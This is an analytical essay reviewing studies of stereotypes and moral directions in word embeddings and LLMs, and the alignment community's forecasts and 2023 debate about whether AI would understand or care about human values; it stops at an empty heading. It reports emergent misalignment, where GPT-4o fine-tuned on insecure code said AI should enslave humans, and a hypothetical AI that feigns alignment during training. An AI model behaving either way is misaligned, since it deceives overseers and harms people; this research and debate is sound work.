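The associations that the WEAT found in word vectors persist in models whose answers reject them. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 appeared almost unprejudiced on a standard test. When a question about two people gave too little information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

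Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test for models whose vectors are secret. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names or labels after each. In one run, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities words to *girl* and five of seven science words to *boy*. The bias score adds the two shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype, and −1 means complete reversal. GPT-4 scored 1 on a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, assigning all eight pleasant words to *white* and all eight unpleasant ones to *black*. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant stereotypes in 19 of the 21 areas they tested. Larger models tended to show more bias.

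Bai and colleagues applied the older method, WEAT, to OpenAI's public embedding models, because GPT-4's own vectors were unavailable. The scores correlated with GPT-4's bias at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 when averaged by stereotype, so a researcher with only the embeddings would have had a fair idea of which stereotypes the chatbot would reproduce.

The task pushes a model towards stereotypes because it requires a choice between *Julia* and *Ben* for the word *wedding*, and a model with no other basis for choosing may use the association it has learned. Bai and colleagues say they wouldn't necessarily want a model to score zero, since it might then be unable to recognise stereotypes when others use them. Their results on decisions, described below, are more troubling.

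Other studies report a similar gap between stated and indirect bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little stereotyping in models' answers to direct questions but significant stereotyping in their answers to indirect ones. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training showed this pattern, which suggests that post-training can reduce this kind of bias.

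Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training also increases implicit bias by making models less aware of race. Models trained this way often fail to represent race internally, much as a person who claims not to see race may miss a racial stereotype.

By 2026 many models wrote out intermediate reasoning before they answered. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai's test on newer models with and without this step, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before.

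| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the bias by more than two thirds in the OpenAI and Claude models and made no significant difference in the other two. The OpenAI row is harder to interpret because it compares two different models, while the Claude row compares Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and on.

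Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that often appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones, such as *restore* (near *peace*) and *cause* (near *damage*). The models linked these words with pleasant and unpleasant ones as people do, and reasoning didn't weaken the link. This means reasoning probably doesn't suppress everything a model has learned from neighbouring words. More likely, it allowed some models to identify a social stereotype and apply what post-training had taught them about it, while the associations themselves probably remained.

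### Knowledge and conduct

Bai and colleagues also tested whether models' associations affect their decisions. They asked GPT-4 to invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who were running a wedding workshop and a management workshop. GPT-4 tended to have Ben lead the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Across the models, decisions were biased in 19 of 21 areas, though less strongly than the word associations.

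To connect the two measures, the researchers had GPT-4 complete the word task and then make a decision in the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. This may overstate the link, because GPT-4's word assignments were still in its context when it made the decision. GPT-4 was much fairer when it considered one person at a time, approving of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

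GPT-4 could therefore reject a prejudice when asked about it and still follow it in a decision. A practical task may never prompt the moral judgment that a direct question invites. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses, it largely failed to detect the bias, so it may not have recognised the prejudice it had rejected in these decisions. Post-training did have some effect on conduct, since the models refused to answer in 20% of the decision tests, most often on guilt and weapons, though they never refused the word association task.

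The experiments on moral directions don't show that the moral categories in a model's vectors determine what it does in a practical task. Yu and colleagues shifted directions while models answered questionnaires, but did not comprehensively measure the effects on other behaviour, such as refusing requests. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a category's direction changed how a model continued texts about that category, but did not check whether removing a random direction would have had the same effect.

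Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model often gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, though nothing in the examples mentioned such ideas.

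In a second version of the experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but for users who had requested it for a computer security class. The malicious answers largely disappeared. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from whether writing it wronged the user. The model trained on the original version had generalised from one kind of harm to others that people would also condemn, which suggests that its grasp of right and wrong did affect its behaviour, although the training made it behave worse as a result.

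## Forecasts made at the time, and by whom

The researchers who found stereotypes in word vectors in 2017 also predicted that later AI systems would absorb people's prejudices from text. By 2020 the Darmstadt group had extended the prediction to ideas of right and wrong. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI had been asking since 2007 whether a machine would know what people value, and whether it would care. They argued mostly from thought experiments and seldom from evidence about language, and in 2023 they disagreed publicly about what they had predicted.

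### Predictions drawn from word vectors

In his 2016 post for Princeton CITP, Narayanan wrote that AI would "inevitably imbibe" the biases in human language. He expected a system that learned language "sufficiently well" to also learn offensive and harmful associations, but he gave no date and didn't say how strong the associations would be. He also thought that controlling how systems act on these associations would take a long research programme involving ethicists.

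Caliskan and colleagues were a little more cautious in the published paper, predicting that a system able to understand and produce language would acquire "historic cultural associations, some of which can be objectionable". They noted that online translation systems already had some of these biases. No program in 2017 could hold a long, open-ended conversation, so this was a forecast about machines that didn't exist yet. It has held up well, since GPT-4's word associations contain stereotypes.

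Caliskan and colleagues also worried about what would happen "as AI is given agency in our society", for example when employers use it to screen résumés. They recommended specifying acceptable behaviour explicitly, either with mathematical definitions of fairness or by building a system in which one part learns statistical patterns and another is given rules of conduct. They expected the rules to come from outside the text and did not predict that a model might learn from the same text which associations people condemn. Chatbots developed without this division into parts, since post-training mostly adjusts the same network that learned the associations.

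In 2019 and 2020, the Darmstadt group extended the forecast to ideas of right and wrong. It used the phrase "recoverable and accurate imprints", which the 2017 abstract had already applied to historic biases. The new forecast was bolder than the 2017 one, because a system can link a group of people with unpleasant words without containing any judgment that the link is unfair.

### Would a machine know, and would it care?

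The best-known arguments about AI and human values came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a time machine called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Someone uses it to get their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the instruction. Ruling out explosions doesn't help, because she then falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

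Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump concerns how much information an instruction must contain before a powerful machine can follow it safely. It isn't a prediction about what an AI would understand, since the Pump has no intelligence and can't take instructions in English. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected machines to find human values hard to understand.

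Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* comes closer to a forecast about learning. He wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", because no training data given to a young AI could fully define a category such as *good*. He had been arguing with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the emotional values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that an AI far more capable than any person might then fill space with microscopic smiley faces.

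Hibbard replied in 2006 that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do and wouldn't mistake tiny pictures for real smiles. He was one of the early writers who expected learning from human data to help, although he was thinking more of faces and voices than of text. His answer deals with only half of the objection, because a machine that recognises real smiles perfectly could still pursue them at the expense of everything else people want.

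In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it had a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals). If he is right, a machine that learned most of human morality but missed one important part could still produce a worthless future. A moral score that correlates at 0.8 with people's answers would then be far from good enough to use as the machine's goal, though it would still be evidence that text contains moral information.

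In 2013 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in reply to critics who thought that a machine too stupid to understand "make people happy" would be too stupid to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand people's wishes, perhaps better than they do themselves, but argued that this understanding would come too late. Programmers have to write the goals of an early version before it improves itself, when there is "no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". The resulting superintelligence would understand what the programmers meant but have no reason to give up the goals it already had.

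Bensinger also expected intelligence to be easier to train than goodness. He argued that a program gets constant feedback from the world on how well it reasons, whereas it is hard to set up a process that rewards increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers now do something similar when they train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, although people can rate a wrong answer highly.

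The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal was to make people happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," Bostrom wrote, but it would care about the programmers' intentions only as a means to its own goal. He also argued that the programmers could not simply write down what they meant, because programming languages have no term for happiness and a definition would have to end in mathematical operations and memory addresses.

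Readers still disagree about what Bostrom's argument implies about when an AI would have a good concept of happiness. On one reading, he must have expected that no AI would have one until it was too powerful to correct, because otherwise the programmers could take the concept from a weaker AI and use it to define the goal. On another, he may have expected a weaker AI to have the concept in a form that nobody could find or use. Word vectors are relevant to the second reading because from 2016 onwards researchers were finding usable directions in them with a few pairs of opposite words.

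Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's essays don't mention word vectors, and neither do Bostrom's passages on happiness. The earlier essays predate word2vec, but some evidence was already available from Turney and Littman, who in 2003 had separated words of praise from words of criticism using only counts from web pages.

### Learning values from data

MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), proposed that machines could "inductively learn values from training data". MIRI's researchers did not expect anyone to write out human values by hand. They compared the problem to identifying cats in pictures, where writing a rule is implausibly difficult but a program can learn from examples.

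The agenda added that knowing the intended goal would not be enough, since people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had warned in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". Both documents appeared at about the same time as the first tests for bias in word vectors, but the passages Barnett quotes don't mention those tests.

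John Wentworth (2020) made a more definite forecast, with probabilities, in *Alignment By Default*. He asked whether alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, might happen without special effort if developers simply kept giving neural networks more data and computing power.

He began with a puzzle about prediction. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain everything about that person's values, but nobody could pick the values out and use them as a goal. Real neural networks seem easier to read. Some networks trained only to predict contain one neuron, or one direction among a few neurons, that responds to trees.

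Wentworth's explanation was that *tree* is a "natural abstraction". The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better if it discards those details and keeps a summary. He thought the same would probably hold for human values, and he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of them.

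Developers would then train the system further on data about what people want. This data would be an imperfect stand-in for people's values, and a system that learned it exactly would learn its faults too. But if the data is noisy, the system might do well by using the representation of human values it already has. The data would have to be good enough to point to that representation, but too poor for the system to work out how people had collected it. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that met both conditions, and he gave this step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the first one succeeded.

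Multiplying the two steps gives 7% to 14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that. He most expected to end up with a system that had learned to appear to do what people wanted. So he thought a predictive system would probably represent human values, but further training probably wouldn't make it pursue them.

Wentworth calls the internal representation an "embedding", but he means the place of a concept inside a network. He doesn't cite word embeddings, although Bolukbasi and colleagues had published their gender direction four years earlier and the Darmstadt group had reported a moral direction in BERT the previous December.

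Reviewers doubted parts of the argument. One pointed out that a model trained on text doesn't need natural abstractions to learn about human values, because it can learn how people use the phrase "human values" in their writing. But the reviewer expected the model to learn "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things", and did not want to live with a machine that pursued the values of the average YouTube video. This reviewer thought 10% was much too high.

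Another reviewer restated the idea in terms of data, saying that a system that already predicts human behaviour needs fewer labelled examples to learn human values, but still needs some, and that those examples can mislead it in the usual ways. Wentworth clarified that he was confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about values, since they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

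### The 2023 argument over what had been predicted

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment easier than they had before. His argument concerned a task between understanding human values and caring about them, which is to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gives its ratings to anyone who asks, and Barnett thought that a successor could serve as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected an AI to be unable to understand them.

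Barnett collected passages in which MIRI's researchers had treated this task as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks of this kind.

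Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, it is straightforward in theory to make a machine's beliefs accurate but hard to shape its preferences. He thought the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to go into the preferences. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said he was not making the claim Yudkowsky was rejecting.

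A commenter called gallabytes objected that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand people, and that the dispute was about earlier systems. In 2010 someone had commented that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky had answered "Well said." If that were true, machines would master language only shortly before they became powerful enough to take over, leaving developers little time to use the ability. Bensinger had conceded that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

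A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a mistake about when machines would learn language doesn't show that they considered language a major part of the alignment problem. Another commenter denied that the 2010 remark was mistaken, because in context it allowed for a few decades between understanding English and controlling the Earth.

The written record supports Yudkowsky on the first point, since he, Bensinger and Bostrom all distinguished understanding from caring years before GPT-4. But it supports his critics on the second, because all three also reasoned as if programmers would have to set a machine's goals before any machine had a usable grasp of human concepts. The 2008 remark about "communication" is also hard to read as a claim only about caring. In a 2022 exchange, a defender of Yudkowsky's position acknowledged being surprised, like most people, by how well that year's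 AI systems learned fuzzy human concepts.

The participants also disagreed about whether Barnett's rating function would help. One reduced his proposal to a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. A critic answered that an instruction to phone a random number and ask the same question is just as short and solves nothing. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI, knows less and lacks the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share all its knowledge.

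The underlying question was why preferences should be harder to teach than beliefs. One reply was that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. A model with wrong ideas about human psychology makes bad predictions, and training corrects them, but a model that places no value on human welfare can still be excellent at astrophysics. Critics responded that developers decide what training penalises, and can penalise bad conduct as well as bad predictions.

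The counterexample was a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi and which has worked out that pleasing its programmers will help. It behaves exactly as intended during training, so training has nothing to correct. The example explains why accurate predictions about morality are weak evidence of good motives, though it doesn't show whether real training produces such systems.

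Barnett also thought there was a better than 50% chance that developers could get a safe AI of roughly human ability by having one model rate outcomes and training another on the ratings. His plan assumed that someone would solve "inner alignment", which means getting the trained system to actually adopt the goal it was trained on. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, said this sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". Barnett's figure isn't directly comparable to Wentworth's 10%, because Wentworth's estimate includes the step that Barnett assumed.

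Soares suggested a test in which developers would train a model only on data up to 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's later proposal, in which a machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This test is much harder than repeating common moral judgments, because the model has to invent a way of dealing with their limits.

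Martin Randall pointed out in a comment that Yudkowsky had published a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from AI, and counted Barnett's argument as an answer to part of one. According to another comment, GPT-4's ability to represent human values was no surprise. Yudkowsky traced human values to evolution, so on his view they can't contain more information than the human genome, and the commenter estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times larger than the genome. An accurate representation of human values in a model much smaller than the genome would be surprising.

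The human genome's three billion or so letters take up about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each, and the large version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, takes up about 1.4 gigabytes at the usual precision. BERT is thus roughly the genome's size, and its moral scores were only moderately accurate, so it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view either. Barnett's essay mentions neither BERT nor word embeddings.

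### A direction for wellbeing

One study from the same year did connect the work on embeddings with the debate about AI risk. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) cited both Bolukbasi's gender direction and the Darmstadt group's moral direction, and used PCA to look for a direction that tracks human wellbeing. They published it through FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation.

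They tested 14 models on about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, the collection by Hendrycks and colleagues that also supplied everyday moral situations for the BERT study. The pairs come from the part of ETHICS based on utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise wellbeing, and the labels record which scenario in each pair people found more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

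Freire and colleagues compared two methods. The first applied PCA to the vectors of single scenarios. The second put two scenarios into one prompt, such as "S is more pleasant than T", subtracted the vector for the same prompt with the scenarios swapped, and applied PCA to the differences. When they used one direction, they needed the labels only to decide which end was pleasant.

| Method | Accuracy |
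|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| One direction, single scenarios, best result | 68.4% |
| One direction, paired scenarios, best result | 73.7% |
| BERT-large, trained on the labelled examples | 74.6% |

The best result came from an OpenAI embedding model that nobody had trained on these examples. Accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 50 directions. Larger models did not always do better, and a prompt that helped one model could make another worse.

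Freire and colleagues call the single direction "a reasonable utility function", meaning a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. That description is generous, because the direction gets more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its 73.7% accuracy is also the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, and some of the prompts explicitly mention pleasantness. The direction measures valence, as does the one in the Moral Choice Machine.

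A commenter denied that the study had much to do with alignment, writing that finding such a direction was about as relevant as finding one for how much something resembles a chair. The commenter argued that the labels in ETHICS reflected a very simple moral theory and that there was no reason to think an AI couldn't model it. Another commenter repeated the older argument that an AI will easily learn what people want and that the hard part is getting it to care.

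The researchers answered that they had preferred to measure what models know rather than argue about it. They left open whether a model's knowledge of wellbeing is robust enough to serve as a machine's goal. They had run the experiments before GPT-4 came out, and ended the project that spring because GPT-4 had made it even clearer that larger models do better on such questions.

The chair comparison correctly illustrates that a direction in a model's vectors doesn't show what the model will do, but it leaves out that developers need some way of referring to people's wellbeing if they want to train a system to protect it. Bensinger and Bostrom had both thought that part of the danger was that programmers would lack one when they set the system's goals. The direction that Freire and colleagues found is too inaccurate to fill that gap, but it came from a model far short of superintelligence,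 when developers could still change what they built.

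## What the results share, and how strong a forecast each supported

The table compares the main embedding results that a forecaster in 2021 could have used to draw conclusions about later models.

| Result | Learned from | Who chose the test words | Checked against | What it scored | Link to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and criticism, 2003 | Text alone | Researchers chose the 14 reference words | Human labels | Single words | None |
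| Word2vec analogies, 2013 | Text alone | Researchers | Their own list of right answers | Words and short phrases | None |
| Gender direction, 2016 | Text alone | Researchers and crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' judgments | Words and short phrases | A hypothetical search engine |
| WEAT, 2017 | Text alone | Psychologists, for earlier tests on people | Group results from people, job statistics | Single words | Indirect, through a hiring experiment |
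| Size, class and other ratings, 2018 | Text alone | Researchers | Survey ratings | Single words | None |
| Moral Choice Machine, 2019–2020 | Text and labelled sentence pairs | A program, using psychologists' word lists; researchers added phrases | Another embedding and a valence dictionary | Verbs and short phrases | None |
| BERT's moral direction, 2019–2021 | Text and labelled sentence pairs | Researchers, from the Moral Choice Machine's lists | Answers from 263 people, labelled pairs of statements | Verbs, phrases and one-sentence situations | A filter on another model's text |

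The two moral results came from models trained on labelled sentences as well as ordinary text, while the results from text alone concerned other things, such as praise, gender or size. Xie and colleagues' 2020 study of historical texts is a partial exception. It used moral seed words and ordinary word vectors, but had few human judgments of right and wrong to compare with. No row compares a model trained on text alone with people's moral ratings of whole situations, the combination a forecaster would most have wanted.

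To get from these results to a forecast about language models, the forecaster needed five claims:

1. Text carries people's evaluations.
2. A model that learns to predict text recovers them.
3. Better models recover them better.
4. This extends from single words to whole situations.
5. The model acts accordingly.

A forecast that needs all five can't be more probable than the weakest of them.

### From text to vectors

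Turney and Littman provided good evidence that text carries evaluations as early as 2003, when their counts separated praise from criticism with 83% accuracy. The main objection is that the counts measured approval in general rather than moral approval.

The claim that prediction recovers these evaluations gets slightly more direct support from the gender direction found in 2016 than from the better-known WEAT results of 2017, because the main 2017 figures came from GloVe, which fits a table of word co-occurrence counts instead of predicting words.

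Gender associations are very different from moral judgments, though, and the strongest objection comes from a 2022 finding. Hämmerl and colleagues averaged the vectors of an English BERT model trained only on prediction, and the resulting moral scores had a correlation of −0.13 with people's answers. They also gave an untuned multilingual model a questionnaire on moral values, and its scores were inconsistent and did not resemble human scores. Either prediction had failed to recover moral evaluations or the method couldn't detect them, and a forecaster at the time had no easy way to tell which.

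### Whether better models did better

The evidence clearly supported the claim for general approval. Turney and Littman applied one formula to three corpora, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 83% as the amount of text grew.

To test whether text encodes moral judgments, Schramowski and colleagues scored the questions from their user studies with three kinds of sentence vectors: averaged GloVe vectors, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and Sentence-BERT. GloVe's scores correlated only weakly with people's answers, Google's encoder's correlated more strongly, and Sentence-BERT's correlated most strongly. The three methods rank in the same order on general tests of sentence similarity.

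Results from three models are weak evidence of a trend, and these models differ in much more than quality. Google's encoder and Sentence-BERT both learned partly from labelled sentence pairs, and GloVe did not. The best correlation, 0.78, also came with a new scoring method, in which a direction found by PCA replaced the "yes" and "no" answers.

*BERT has a Moral Compass* also tested Sentence-BERT with the old answers, which shows how much that last change may have mattered. The gap between the average pleasant verb and the average unpleasant verb grew from about 2 standard deviations with Google's encoder to about 3.5, but the newer encoder still ranked actions badly. Among phrases, "waste time" scored lowest, followed by "trust strangers" and "blame the media". "Harm people" was ninth from the bottom, and "kill people" wasn't among the ten lowest.

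Later comparisons under more equal conditions gave mixed results. Hämmerl and colleagues tuned several models on the same labelled pairs, in translation. The Czech model, trained on 80 gigabytes of Czech text, reached a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.74 for a multilingual model trained on 4.4 gigabytes of Czech. For Arabic, a model trained on 24 gigabytes scored 0.76 and one trained on 5.4 gigabytes scored 0.77. In English, a tuned model of ordinary size scored 0.86, while the large version of Sentence-BERT scored 0.79. A forecaster therefore had good reason to expect better models to track pleasantness better, but only weak evidence that they would also track morality better.

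### From words to situations

In 2020, the Moral Choice Machine ranked "kill time" above "kill people", but it also produced many rankings that made no sense. In a less noticed test in the same article, Schramowski and colleagues used the same encoder to compare open questions with possible answers, and this test helps to explain both kinds of ranking.

| Question | Best answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|
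| What is good behavior? | Love your parents (0.29) | Rob a bank (0.10) |
| What to put in the toaster? | Bread (0.62) | My hamster (0.39) |
| What am I afraid of? | Clowns (0.48) | Hairdresser (0.09) |

The cosines seem to measure how well an answer fits a question, whatever the question is about. Measuring fit produces some sensible moral rankings without any separate notion of right and wrong. But scores from different questions can't be compared, since the hamster in the toaster scores higher than loving one's parents.

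The best support for extending the claim to situations came in 2021, when BERT's moral direction picked the better statement in 84% of 966 pairs. The same paper reports a test of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model trained to predict text. GPT-3's vectors weren't public, so Schramowski and colleagues gave it two example questions with answers, "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?", and then asked it the questions from their user studies. It gave the majority's answer 86% of the time, compared with 54% for guessing. This test comes closest to the combination missing from the table, because GPT-3 needed no labelled sentence pairs and answered in words. However, the test covered only verbs and short phrases, and takes up just one paragraph of the paper.

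Most of these phrases contain a word that indicates the answer by itself, and scores from the period were unreliable when the answer depended on how words combine, as with negation. There were also signs that the scores didn't reflect answers to a moral question. Schramowski and colleagues got equally high correlations when they scored bare phrases, such as "kill people", without the words "Should I". In the 2019 version, "kill time" scored about four times as high as "be moral".

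Tests of what models wrote were discouraging too. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Arnav Arora and two colleagues, who turned survey questions about values into sentences with a blank to fill. The models' choices mostly correlated very weakly with people's survey answers.

### From scores to conduct

Nobody in this line of work had shown a model acting on its own moral scores. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a hypothetical search for computer science students at Carnegie Mellon University, in which two web pages differ only in the names Mary and John. A search engine that uses word vectors would rank John's page higher, because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names. An association could plausibly do harm this way, but the search engine makes no judgment about anyone.

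Filtering GPT-2 with BERT's direction changed its output, and a stricter threshold changed it more. After toxic openings, at least one of ten continuations was toxic 44% of the time with the threshold at −0.5, 31% at 0 and 29% at 0.5. Without the filter, GPT-2 could continue the opening "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with an obscene insult. With the threshold at 0 it produced "out-of-towner", and at 0.5 it produced "angel in my life", which is sweeter but hardly more ethical.

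The rule came from the researchers, not from GPT-2. The embedding results gave some reason to expect that stereotypes would affect models' decisions, as they later did in GPT-4. They gave almost no reason to expect that a model would refuse to do something because its vector for that act was near "wrong".

### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move a forecast. All the probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster considers two possibilities, that models trained on text will learn moral judgment or that they will only ever track valence, and gives each 50%. Then a study reports that vectors separate verbs like *smile* from verbs like *murder*. Suppose this result is 0.9 likely if models will learn moral judgment and 0.6 likely if they only track valence. The new probability of moral learning is

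(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

The result is striking, but it raises the probability by only ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%, because a program with no moral knowledge would probably have produced it too. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1.5 to 1.

A result is stronger evidence when the two possibilities predict different outcomes. "Kill time" and "kill people" share a verb, and *people* is no less pleasant than *time*, so a program that only adds up pleasantness should often rank them in the wrong order. The table continues the example with this result, then a failure in which kind adjectives about the victims raised the score of "harm people".

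| Result | Likelihood if models will learn moral judgment | Likelihood if they only track valence | Ratio | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Smile* scores above *murder* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| "Kill time" scores above "kill people" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 82% |
| Kind adjectives raise the score of "harm people" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 75% |

The failure lowers the forecast only a little, because a crude encoder could easily have failed in 2020 even if later models were going to succeed.

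The 0.3 is the number most open to dispute. "Kill time" is a set phrase, and Google's encoder used vectors for pairs of neighbouring words as well as for single words. It could have learned that this pair appears in harmless contexts without encoding why killing people is worse. If a valence tracker would get the order right with probability 0.6 instead, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the forecast rises only from 60% to 69%. Selection is also a problem. Schramowski and colleagues scored more than a hundred phrases, so a few sensible contrasts would have appeared by chance, and a forecaster who counts "kill time" as evidence also has to count "torture prisoners".

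### Results that share their parts

The table multiplies the ratios, which is valid only if the results are independent under each possibility. Someone who already knew whether models will learn moral judgment should not find one result more likely after seeing another. The embedding results fail this condition badly because they reuse one another's materials.

*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), which extends the WEAT to other languages, describes that test as applying the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings "of the same stimuli". The Darmstadt group then selected its 100 dos and don'ts using merged lists of pleasant and unpleasant words from Implicit Association Tests. Of the 64 verbs that define BERT's moral direction, 28 are among those 100. The BERT work also reused the ten question templates and involved most of the same researchers.

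Suppose that five studies of this kind each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on their own. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of 7.6 to 1 and raise a 50% forecast to 88%. But once the first study has succeeded, a second that uses the same verbs and questions will probably succeed whether or not the forecast is correct, say with likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.90. Its ratio is then only 1.06. If the same is true of the other three, all five together give odds of about 1.9 to 1, or 65%, which is five points more than the first study alone.

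By the same reasoning, a study with new materials adds more evidence than another repetition. The check with random verbs may be the most informative one in the BERT paper, since two of the three sets still gave moderate correlations that the pleasant and unpleasant word lists can't explain.

### What an observer in 2017 could have expected

In 2017, it was reasonable to expect several futures other than chatbots that give moral advice. Anyone who has since asked a chatbot for such advice will find it hard not to read that year's results as predicting them.

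The most obvious forecast was that models would continue to learn only valence, or how pleasant a word is. Nothing published by 2017 ruled this out, since a program that recorded only which words were pleasant would have passed the tests on flowers, insects and names. The Moral Choice Machine then fitted this forecast better than the rival forecast that models would learn moral judgments, since *rot* scored slightly below *murder*. A careful forecaster might well have become less confident about moral learning between 2017 and 2020.

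Another possibility was that text would leave out the morality people take for granted, much as writers seldom specify that a nurse is female. Few people write that murder is wrong, but newspapers often report murders. A model could therefore have learned that killing is common and newsworthy but very little about disapproval of it. Word vectors had captured the association between nurses and women even though writers seldom state it, but nobody had shown that they could also capture disapproval of crimes.

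It was also reasonable to expect that writers disagree too much for word embeddings to capture a shared moral judgment. A web crawl includes sermons, threats and jokes, and averaging over all of them might have produced judgments that nobody held.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender bias in vectors trained on Google News, although they write that one might have hoped for little, since professional journalists wrote many of the articles. They add that none of the hundreds or thousands of papers on word embeddings had recognised how sexist the embeddings were.

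How surprising the results seemed depended on what readers already believed. Bryson (2016) held that meaning is use, and on that view a program that learns how words are used will learn prejudice too. *The new AI is so lifelike it's prejudiced!*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log responding to the 2016 draft, traced the method to Gerard Salton's work in the 1960s, which represented documents as lists of word counts. For readers with this background, the method was mostly familiar, but using it to look for prejudice was new.

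Hindsight also affects which results people remember. The direction that separated *thank* from *murder* became well known, while the finding that the main direction among random verbs had nothing to do with right and wrong appeared only in a supplement. A forecaster in 2017 could have guarded against this by writing down a test in advance, such as whether a score separates theft from illness. Anyone with a set of word vectors could have run a rough version the same day, and the result would have been more informative than another list of pleasant verbs.

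### Underused, or beside the point

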